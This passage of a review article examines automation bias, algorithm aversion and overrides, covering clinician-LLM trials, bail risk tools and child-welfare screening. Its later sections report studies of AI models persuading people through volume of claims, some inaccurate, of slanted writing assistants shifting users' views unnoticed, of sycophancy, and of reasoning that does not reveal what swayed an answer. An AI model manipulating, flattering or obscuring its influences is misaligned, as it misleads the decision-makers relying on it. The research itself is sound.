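*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial with a similar design, using 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. All the doctors received advice containing errors in three of six cases, and half also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because both groups received the wrong advice, this difference measures the benefit of the cues and can't be compared with the 14 points from the earlier trial.

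Neither trial recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did record this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors from 21 countries 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources, and could change their own answer. Every doctor answered every question both ways, so there was no random assignment. The errors in the advice were CORA's own.

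In 48 decisions, a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%) and gave it up in 17. In another 171 decisions, the doctor started with a wrong answer and CORA gave the right one. The doctors switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these (64%). They therefore over-relied and under-relied on CORA at almost the same rate, about 35%. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong.

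Whether doctors kept a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one seemed to depend on its citations. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The researchers had told doctors to judge the sources without regard to whether the answer was correct, but doctors who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The number of cases is also small. Even so, the wide gap suggests that doctors were reading the evidence and that bad evidence could mislead them.

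Liu and colleagues describe a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below the baseline without advice. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow confident advice.

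### Dutch experiments on dismissing a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Their scenario drew on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score even though she had a good reputation and record. Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a Dutch secondary school and had to let one of three new teachers go. (Members of the public can sit on such boards in the Netherlands.)

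For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the predictions were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to follow the score or the evaluation. In the table, "followed the score" means dismissing the teacher with the 4.

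| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Whether the score came from the algorithm or the consultants made no significant difference to the citizens' choices. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from the algorithm, which is the opposite of automation bias. The two citizen samples together were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so the citizens may still have had a smaller bias towards the algorithm.

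So few participants followed either the algorithms or the consultants that the results also count against automatic deference in this setting. Equal deference to both would not be enough to show this, since people might trust both too much.

The experiments can't measure over-reliance on the score. The teachers were imaginary, so there is no fact about which one would have performed worst, and someone who believed that the score was 95% accurate could reasonably have followed it over one officer's opinion. The large majority who went against the score may have relied on it too little.

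### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in the March 2020 experiment by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, while others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% when it counted against the Dutch one.

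The evidence is weaker than that difference suggests. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.04, or 0.08 on the usual two-sided test). The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, which makes the one-sided test defensible. But the result lost significance when they excluded people who had not read the task properly.

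Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They followed it for 12.9% of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 6.2% of the Dutch ones. Participants who thought an algorithm had produced it followed it for 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both sources, because the difference between the sources could be due to chance. They may be right, but a gap of one percentage point is little evidence that people followed the algorithm selectively. The small gap is clearer evidence against their other prediction, that an algorithm's apparent neutrality would make the bias worse by giving people an excuse for it.

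The survey may also have understated the problem, because people often hide prejudice from researchers. A school board meeting in private might behave differently.

The civil servants took part just after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to select benefit applications for further checks, with nationality as one of its criteria. Officials then examined these applications by hand. They wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the survey went out the following month.

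The pattern was now reversed: civil servants followed the low score for 5.0% of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3% of the Dutch ones, whether it came from the algorithm or from consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. About a third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants, which also fits this explanation.

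But the civil servants may only have wanted to look fair, particularly since a panel with government links had invited them. Professional training could also have made them less prone to stereotyping than the citizens, although the researchers cite other studies that found discrimination among officials. Without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, the study can't establish which of these explanations is correct.

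The scandal is only partial evidence of selective adherence. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. But showing selective adherence would require evidence that officials accepted the algorithm's flags less readily when they concerned other families.

American research provides more support for selective adherence. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one, and court records from Kentucky suggest that judges there do something similar. Any office that uses risk scores therefore has reason to worry about selective adherence, even though the Dutch experiments provide little evidence of it.

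### A chatbot in two Chinese hospitals

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but they don't measure how often this happens at work. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of uncritical acceptance in a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a medical history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists received only the age and sex of the other patients.

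If the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions, their notes on those patients should have differed from their notes on the others. A statistical classifier did no better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.57). The researchers also found no significant difference in any of the notes' five parts: history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment.

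Tao and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they call it compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's output. The researchers planted no errors, and a specialist who accepts a correct diagnosis writes the same note as one who reaches it independently. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in about 67% of cases and disagreed in less than 6%. In the rest, the specialist recorded no diagnosis. Reviewers also rated the notes as much less complete and relevant than the chatbot's reports, so the classifier may have had little information to use.

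The reports affected the specialists' work in other ways. Consultations with the chatbot lasted just over three minutes, 29% less than in the group without it. Of the 72 specialists who found the tool useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. They may have used these to confirm what they already thought or to decide what to ask. The trial makes it unlikely that the chatbot caused a large, systematic change in what doctors recorded, but it would not have detected a few harmful errors among hundreds of sound reports.

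### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because the researchers compared different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with human experts, and Tao and colleagues compared advice with no advice. Wrong advice can do a lot of harm even if its source makes no difference, as happened when doctors received the same errors from an AI and from a human expert.

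This doesn't explain why only about one Dutch citizen in ten followed the score while most radiologists gave a wrong category after a wrong suggestion. The studies also differed in several ways that could affect deference.

| Study | Pieces of advice per person | How often the advice was wrong | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 | 12 of the last 40 | The image |
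| Trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan | 6 | 3 of 6 in one group | The written case |
| Chanda and colleagues | 16 | About 1 in 8 | The written question and cited sources |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1 set of scores | No right answer | A written evaluation beside the score |
| Tao and colleagues | About 12 reports | Unknown | The patient in the room |

The visibility of contrary evidence is probably the most important of these. The Dutch participants saw a plainly worded evaluation next to the score, and the specialists in China met the patient straight after reading the report. A mammogram also contains the evidence against a wrong suggestion, but a reader needs skill to see it. In the CORA results, doctors nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they could see that its sources did not support it. But visible evidence is not enough if people are too busy to look at it, as happened with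 the students in the flight simulator, who had accurate gauges in front of them.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Understanding that a teacher has had a bad evaluation takes no special training, whereas the radiologists miscategorised about a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestion was right. A person who is unsure has good reason to give weight to advice, especially after it has been right ten times in a row. Some of the effect in the mammography experiment may therefore be sensible deference to advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, rather than neglect of evidence the radiologists could see.

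The high error rates in the medical experiments could bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so doctors using a more accurate tool might catch a smaller share of its mistakes, but they would also encounter fewer mistakes. The total harm depends on both, so an experiment in which half or a third of the advice is wrong can't show how much harm to expect in a hospital.

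Experience with a task seems to protect people against wrong advice, but experience with a reliable tool may make them more likely to accept it. The senior radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the junior ones, and Liu and colleagues report that non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials could become more deferential as they get used to tools that perform well, which a one-off survey could not detect. The Dutch participants made a single decision with a score they had never seen before, whereas pilots and doctors may use the same equipment for years.

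## Ignoring and overriding advice

Decision-makers also reject advice, and in some offices they reject most of it. An *override* is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. It may correct a mistake in the advice or introduce a new one, and an auditor who only counts overrides can't tell which. Some overrides aren't a response to the advice, because the person had decided before looking at it.

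### Why people reject advice

People have good reason to reject a tool's advice when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge at a bail hearing reads a police officer's account of the arrest and may hear from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists these among the information a judge may have beyond the inputs to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the scoring tool used there.

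People may also reject a tool because they have seen it make mistakes. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, often their own. One task was to use admissions data to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

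Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported *algorithm appreciation* in 2019. Their participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible, because these participants had generally not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Officials are more like those forecasters, since they usually compare a tool with their own judgement.

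Whether people ignore advice may also depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis and algorithm aversion in forecasting. Even very good forecasts of what people will do are often wrong, so users have more chances to see them fail.

A judge can also believe a tool's prediction and still reject its recommendation. Suppose a tool recommends bail whenever the risk of re-arrest exceeds 20%. That threshold implies that failing to set bail for someone who is then re-arrested is four times as bad as setting it needlessly. A judge who thinks it is twice as bad would set bail only when the risk exceeds 33%. She would therefore override the tool for a defendant with a 25% risk, even though she accepts that estimate.

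Public pressure can change how often judges override algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed new offences changed little.

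*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many that didn't matter. A hospital tool might monitor 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are about to get dangerously ill. If it catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it produces 114 alerts, of which 98 are false. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about six times in seven, but would dismiss the 16 correct ones.

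Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Those figures don't show how many of these overrides were due to alert fatigue, because a doctor may already know about a drug interaction and have accepted the risk.

### Utah judges and release recommendations

The Utah trial of the PSA, which Imai and colleagues published in 2026, shows how misleading an acceptance rate can be. It covered 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges saw the scores and a recommendation for about half of the defendants, chosen at random. The table gives the results as shares of all cases in each group. "Release" means release without cash bail.

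| Recommendation and decision | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Among cases where judges saw the score, the PSA recommended release in 64.1%, and in 18.0% it recommended release and the judge released the defendant. Judges therefore followed 28% of release recommendations and rejected 72%.

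When judges didn't see the score, they released 20% of the defendants whom the PSA would have recommended for release (13.3 out of 66.0), compared with 28% when they saw it. Showing the advice therefore raised the release rate by about eight percentage points, and most of the releases would probably have happened anyway.

When the PSA did not recommend release, judges set bail in 85% of cases when they did not see the score and 84% when they did. The advice made no visible difference, probably because judges already favoured bail for these defendants.

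Because they decided without a hearing, the judges had little information beyond the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and any criminal records they looked up. They may have overridden some recommendations because of details in the officer's statement. But judges set bail in 82% of all cases when they didn't see the score, so most overrides more likely happened because they were willing to set bail at lower risk than the people who wrote the recommendations. The trial can't separate the two explanations.

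### Dane County: different decisions, similar outcomes

The Dane County trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Judges received a printout with the PSA scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 early cases, and its figures allow the same calculation as in Utah.

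| Trial | Recommendation | Judge agreed, score not shown | Judge agreed, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Release without bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah | Something stricter | 85% | 84% |
| Dane County | Release without bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

Utah judges were harsher than the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), while Dane County judges were more lenient. Yet showing judges the score raised their overall agreement with the tool by about six percentage points in both places. Someone who looked only at how often judges overrode the PSA would get very different impressions of its influence in the two places.

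*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show that the advice moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%, mostly because more of them got bail of $500 or less.

The researchers found no evidence that these changes improved or worsened outcomes. Police re-arrested 28% of defendants in the group with the PSA and 27% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, new violent offences, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

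Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changed what defendants did. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if the court set a low cash bail. If that is right, judges would have gained little by setting bail differently, even with perfect predictions.

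### Kentucky judges after a change in the law

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Megan Stevenson reported in 2018 that judges at first changed how they set bail, but that the number of people released rose only slightly. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. A short trial of a new tool could therefore overstate its lasting influence.

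According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky found that the gap in detention between black and white defendants grew after the reform, for two reasons. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones, the kind of selective adherence that the Dutch experiments looked for.

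Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities once she accounted for different trends between regions. The two studies may disagree less than it seems, because part of the gap Albright found came from differences between counties. But overrides that differ by race within a county are harder to explain by geography. Judges may have known other things about the defendants, so these differences don't prove prejudice, but a court that allows overrides needs to check for them.

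Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it by comparing cases with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the algorithm's predictions were the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less harmful to the judge. If so, some judges override a score because releasing the defendant feels too risky for them personally.

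### When overrides raise accuracy

For a yes-or-no question with a right answer, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Overriding means giving the opposite answer to the tool's. If the override is right, the tool was wrong and the person has gained one correct answer. If it is wrong, the tool was right and the person has lost one. The effect on accuracy is therefore

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

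Suppose a tool is right in 80% of cases and an official overrides it in 10% of them.

| Overrides that are right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 74% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 84% |

If the official picked cases to override at random, she would be right in 20% of them, as in the first row, because the tool is wrong in 20% of cases. To break even, she has to pick cases in which the tool is wrong 50% of the time, two and a half times its usual rate. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, random overrides would be right in only 5% of cases, so she would have to do ten times better than chance. Improving a tool therefore makes it harder to override usefully.

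The caseworker in the invented example of 100 judgements narrowly fails this test. She kept her own answer in 13 of the 30 disagreements and was right in 6 of those 13, so she scored one point lower than the tool.

The dermatology study with CORA gives a real example. Doctors kept a right answer against CORA's wrong one 31 times, but failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times. They would have scored higher by always following it. (With more than two possible answers, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. Overrides then help if they are right more often than the tool would have been in the same cases.)

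The half-right rule also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If a miss is four times as bad as a needless intervention, intervening against the tool's advice is worthwhile when the intervention is needed more than 20% of the time, but declining an intervention the tool recommends is worthwhile only when that decision is right more than 80% of the time. Two judges could therefore override the tool with equal accuracy, but only the one who overrides it to intervene would do any good.

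### Outcomes that nobody observes

Checking whether overrides were right is often impossible, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. If a judge releases a defendant against the tool's advice, the court learns whether he returns for trial, but if she detains him against its advice, nobody learns whether he would have returned. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

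Uneven feedback could distort what decision-makers learn from overriding advice. A judge who releases someone against advice may read about it in the newspaper if that person commits a crime, but a judge who detains someone needlessly gets no such feedback. Experience alone may therefore teach judges that it is safer to override advice by detaining people than by releasing them.

In the Utah data, among defendants whom the PSA recommended for release and whose judges saw the score, 14.8% of those given bail were re-arrested, compared with 11.8% of those released. These rates don't establish whether the judges were right to override the recommendation, because bail may have changed what people did, and some defendants were in jail for part of the time and had less opportunity to offend. Imai and colleagues warn against using the raw rates to conclude either that judges correctly picked out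 riskier people or that most overrides were needless because about 85% of those given bail were not re-arrested.

A randomised trial can solve part of the problem because, on average, the groups with and without advice contain the same number of people who would offend if released. If more of the people released in one group offend, judges must have detained correspondingly fewer people who would offend in that group. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this to calculate how much the advice changed judges' accuracy, even though they can't calculate that accuracy in either group alone.

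Judges in Dane County did not make significantly better decisions with the PSA. The share of wrong decisions was essentially the same with or without it, and seeing the recommendation did not make judges better at picking which ones to reject. Comparing the judges with the PSA alone is harder because no defendant's case was left to the tool, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, they found that following every recommendation would have led to more needless bail than the judges imposed.

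### Do judges' overrides help?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm that advised them. To separate skill from leniency, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Because the rates are equal, for every defendant the judge detains but the algorithm would release, she releases one it would detain. These swaps help only if the people she releases are less likely to miss court or offend than the people she detains in their place.

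The comparison requires outcomes for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judges detained. The researchers could estimate these because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that, in a group with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%. If the trend continues, releasing everyone in the group would lead to misconduct in 14%. The method depends on that extrapolation, although several ways of doing it gave similar results. Without extrapolation, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have been doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumed about the people in detention.

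On this estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The survey answers are only suggestive, but they fit the court records, in which the better judges seemed to make good use of information the algorithm didn't have.

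These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where judges made fewer needless bail decisions than the PSA would have, because the studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compare how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants by risk, while the Dane County analysis compares judges' decisions with the PSA's actual recommendations, which also depend on its threshold for recommending bail. A judge can be worse at ranking defendants and still make fewer mistakes than a tool that recommends bail too readily. This is especially likely when the outcome is rare. Only about 5% of Dane County defendants had a new violent arrest, so anyone who set bail less often would tend to make fewer mistakes if all mistakes counted equally.

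The mid-Atlantic study also relies on the local law, which allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. If judges had other aims, some overrides that look like poor predictions could serve those aims. Results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes that explanation less likely.

Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite research that found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from guidelines for a heart condition. In another study, however, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients. That may mean experts know when the guidelines don't fit, or that doctors are less willing to take advice.

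### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using public records. The tool marks a case as a "mandatory" investigation if the predicted risk that a child will have to be removed from home is high enough. Workers can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

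For some time, the tool's database wrongly returned zeros for parts of families' histories, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those marked by mistake. They rejected the other 43% of the mistaken flags, even though they needed permission to do so.

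The 57% figure does not measure the rate of over-reliance, because "wrong" means only that the score differed from what the tool should have shown. A family just below the cut-off may still need a visit, and workers investigated about 45% of all the cases in the study.

The workers did better when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families in the first group but only 15% in the second. This suggests the workers were finding families who needed help, although no such results exist for families they didn't investigate.

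Many workers may have reached a sound decision without noticing the fault or relying much on the score, because they heard the call, could look up the correct records and had learned to do the job without a score. Cases that should have been marked as mandatory led to an investigation about equally often whatever score appeared. The researchers still think the tool influenced workers, because the share of such cases investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. These two findings are hard to reconcile, and part of the rise may have come from something other than the displayed score.

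In contrast to Albright's findings in Kentucky, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that differences in following the tool widened racial gaps.

### When ignoring advice is a failure

Ignoring advice is clearly a failure when the reason has nothing to do with the case, as when a nurse dismisses an alert unread because the last twenty were false. Similarly, the less skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city became much more likely to detain defendants with low risk scores after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This had no detectable effect on misconduct among the people they released.

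An override that comes from a different view of the harms is harder to evaluate. If the law leaves the judge to weigh a defendant's liberty against public safety, a judge who rejects the tool's threshold is using the discretion the law gives her. If the court has adopted that threshold as its policy, the same override undermines the policy, and defendants with the same risk may get different treatment depending on who hears their case. An institution therefore has to say whether its recommendations settle how to weigh the harms or leave that to the decision-maker.

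The strongest reason for keeping a person involved is that they can learn relevant facts that the tool lacks, including that the tool is broken. But the person also has to be able to tell which facts matter. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied had extra information and still did worse than the algorithm. The Allegheny workers had learned to tell which facts matter before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place can learn it too.

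## Language models as advisers

A Utah judge who rejected a release recommendation knew what she was rejecting, but someone who consults a language model may have nothing so definite to reject. If a ministry official asks a chatbot where to put a new facility, the reply might list three sites, give reasons for and against each, and suggest site C. In a multi-criteria decision analysis, a team would choose the options, criteria, scores and weights in separate steps and could argue about each one, whereas the chatbot's reply combines these steps. If the official picks site A instead, she has overridden the suggestion, but the model still determined which sites she considered.

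The reply usually states no weights either, and it may depend on how she worded the question.

### Working out the implied weights

A recommendation can still imply weights. In the three-option example, C is 30 points safer than B and costs £20 million more, so choosing C over B implies that the full 100-point safety scale is worth at least £67 million. A is 30 points safer than C and costs £30 million more, so choosing C over A implies that the scale is worth at most £100 million. Under the ministry's own weights, it is worth £75 million, which is within that range.

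The official can use the same calculation to test whether the advice is stable. Suppose the model recommends B when she asks for "an affordable site that protects residents" and A when she asks for "a site that protects residents affordably". The first answer implies that the safety scale is worth less than £67 million, and the second implies more than £100 million. No single set of weights fits both answers, even though the ministry's problem hasn't changed. The model may not be using anything like a weighted sum, in which case there are no stable weights to find.

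An answer should change, however, when the new wording adds information. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 30 ambiguous management scenarios. The advice improved after people clarified the ambiguities, especially in how well it respected the constraints in the scenario. An automated evaluator, checked against human judgement, rated the advice, so the result doesn't show that following the advice would have led to better outcomes.

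Asking the model for its reasons may not reveal what influenced its answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) tested whether models abandoned their original choice when the question said that a user or an authority preferred another. The models did this less often when they reasoned step by step. But when their internal representations moved back towards the unbiased answer, the written reasoning rarely contained an explicit correction. An official could therefore read the reasons and still not learn whether her stated preference had affected the answer. She could check the facts in them, such as the cost of a site, but not how much each fact influenced the answer.

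### Models instructed to persuade

The largest measured effects of language models on people's views come from models instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

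| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | Additional shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics and researched them in advance, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Before the debates in the last row, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them.

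The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

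Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims also had almost no relationship with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. These are correlations, but they are a reason to worry that a decision-maker could find an adviser's long, factual-looking briefing convincing because of how much it contains, even if some of it is wrong.

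Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters a great deal for public opinion, but less for a decision that somebody makes on the day of the conversation and can't easily reverse.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to a model or a professional fundraiser. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. In the earlier donation study, advice from models or people did not change how much participants gave. The two studies differ in many ways, but the instruction to persuade may partly explain why their results differ. Hackenburg's experiments therefore show what a model can do when whoever deploys it wants a particular answer. They probably overstate the influence of a model asked for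 balanced advice.

### Opinionated writing assistants

A model can also influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant, based on the now obsolete GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations of their text favouring one side.

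People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. The effect was larger among those who wrote quickly, so some of them may have accepted suggestions to save effort. But it also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

Their opinions shifted too. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant made suggestions favouring social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant. Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the suggestions, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought they were unbalanced. The slant was deliberately strong, so ordinary writing software may have a smaller effect.

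*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen to people who are paying attention. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could judge only the ideas the opinionated assistant presented. Similarly, the official choosing a site may have good reasons for preferring one of the three on the chatbot's list and still miss a better one that the model left out.

### Agreement with the user

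*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. It is the reverse of automation bias, because the model adapts its advice to the user's opinion instead of the user deferring to the model. A decision-maker can then mistake a more polished version of her own opinion for independent support.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, studied patient bias in simulated medical consultations. In 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a medical question set, one model played the patient and another played the doctor. In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully. In the biased version, the patient had already settled on a wrong diagnosis and emphasised whatever seemed to support it, but still mentioned the contrary evidence. After three rounds, the doctor model chose one of four answers.

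| Doctor model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with a biased patient | Biased patient, with a second model making the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

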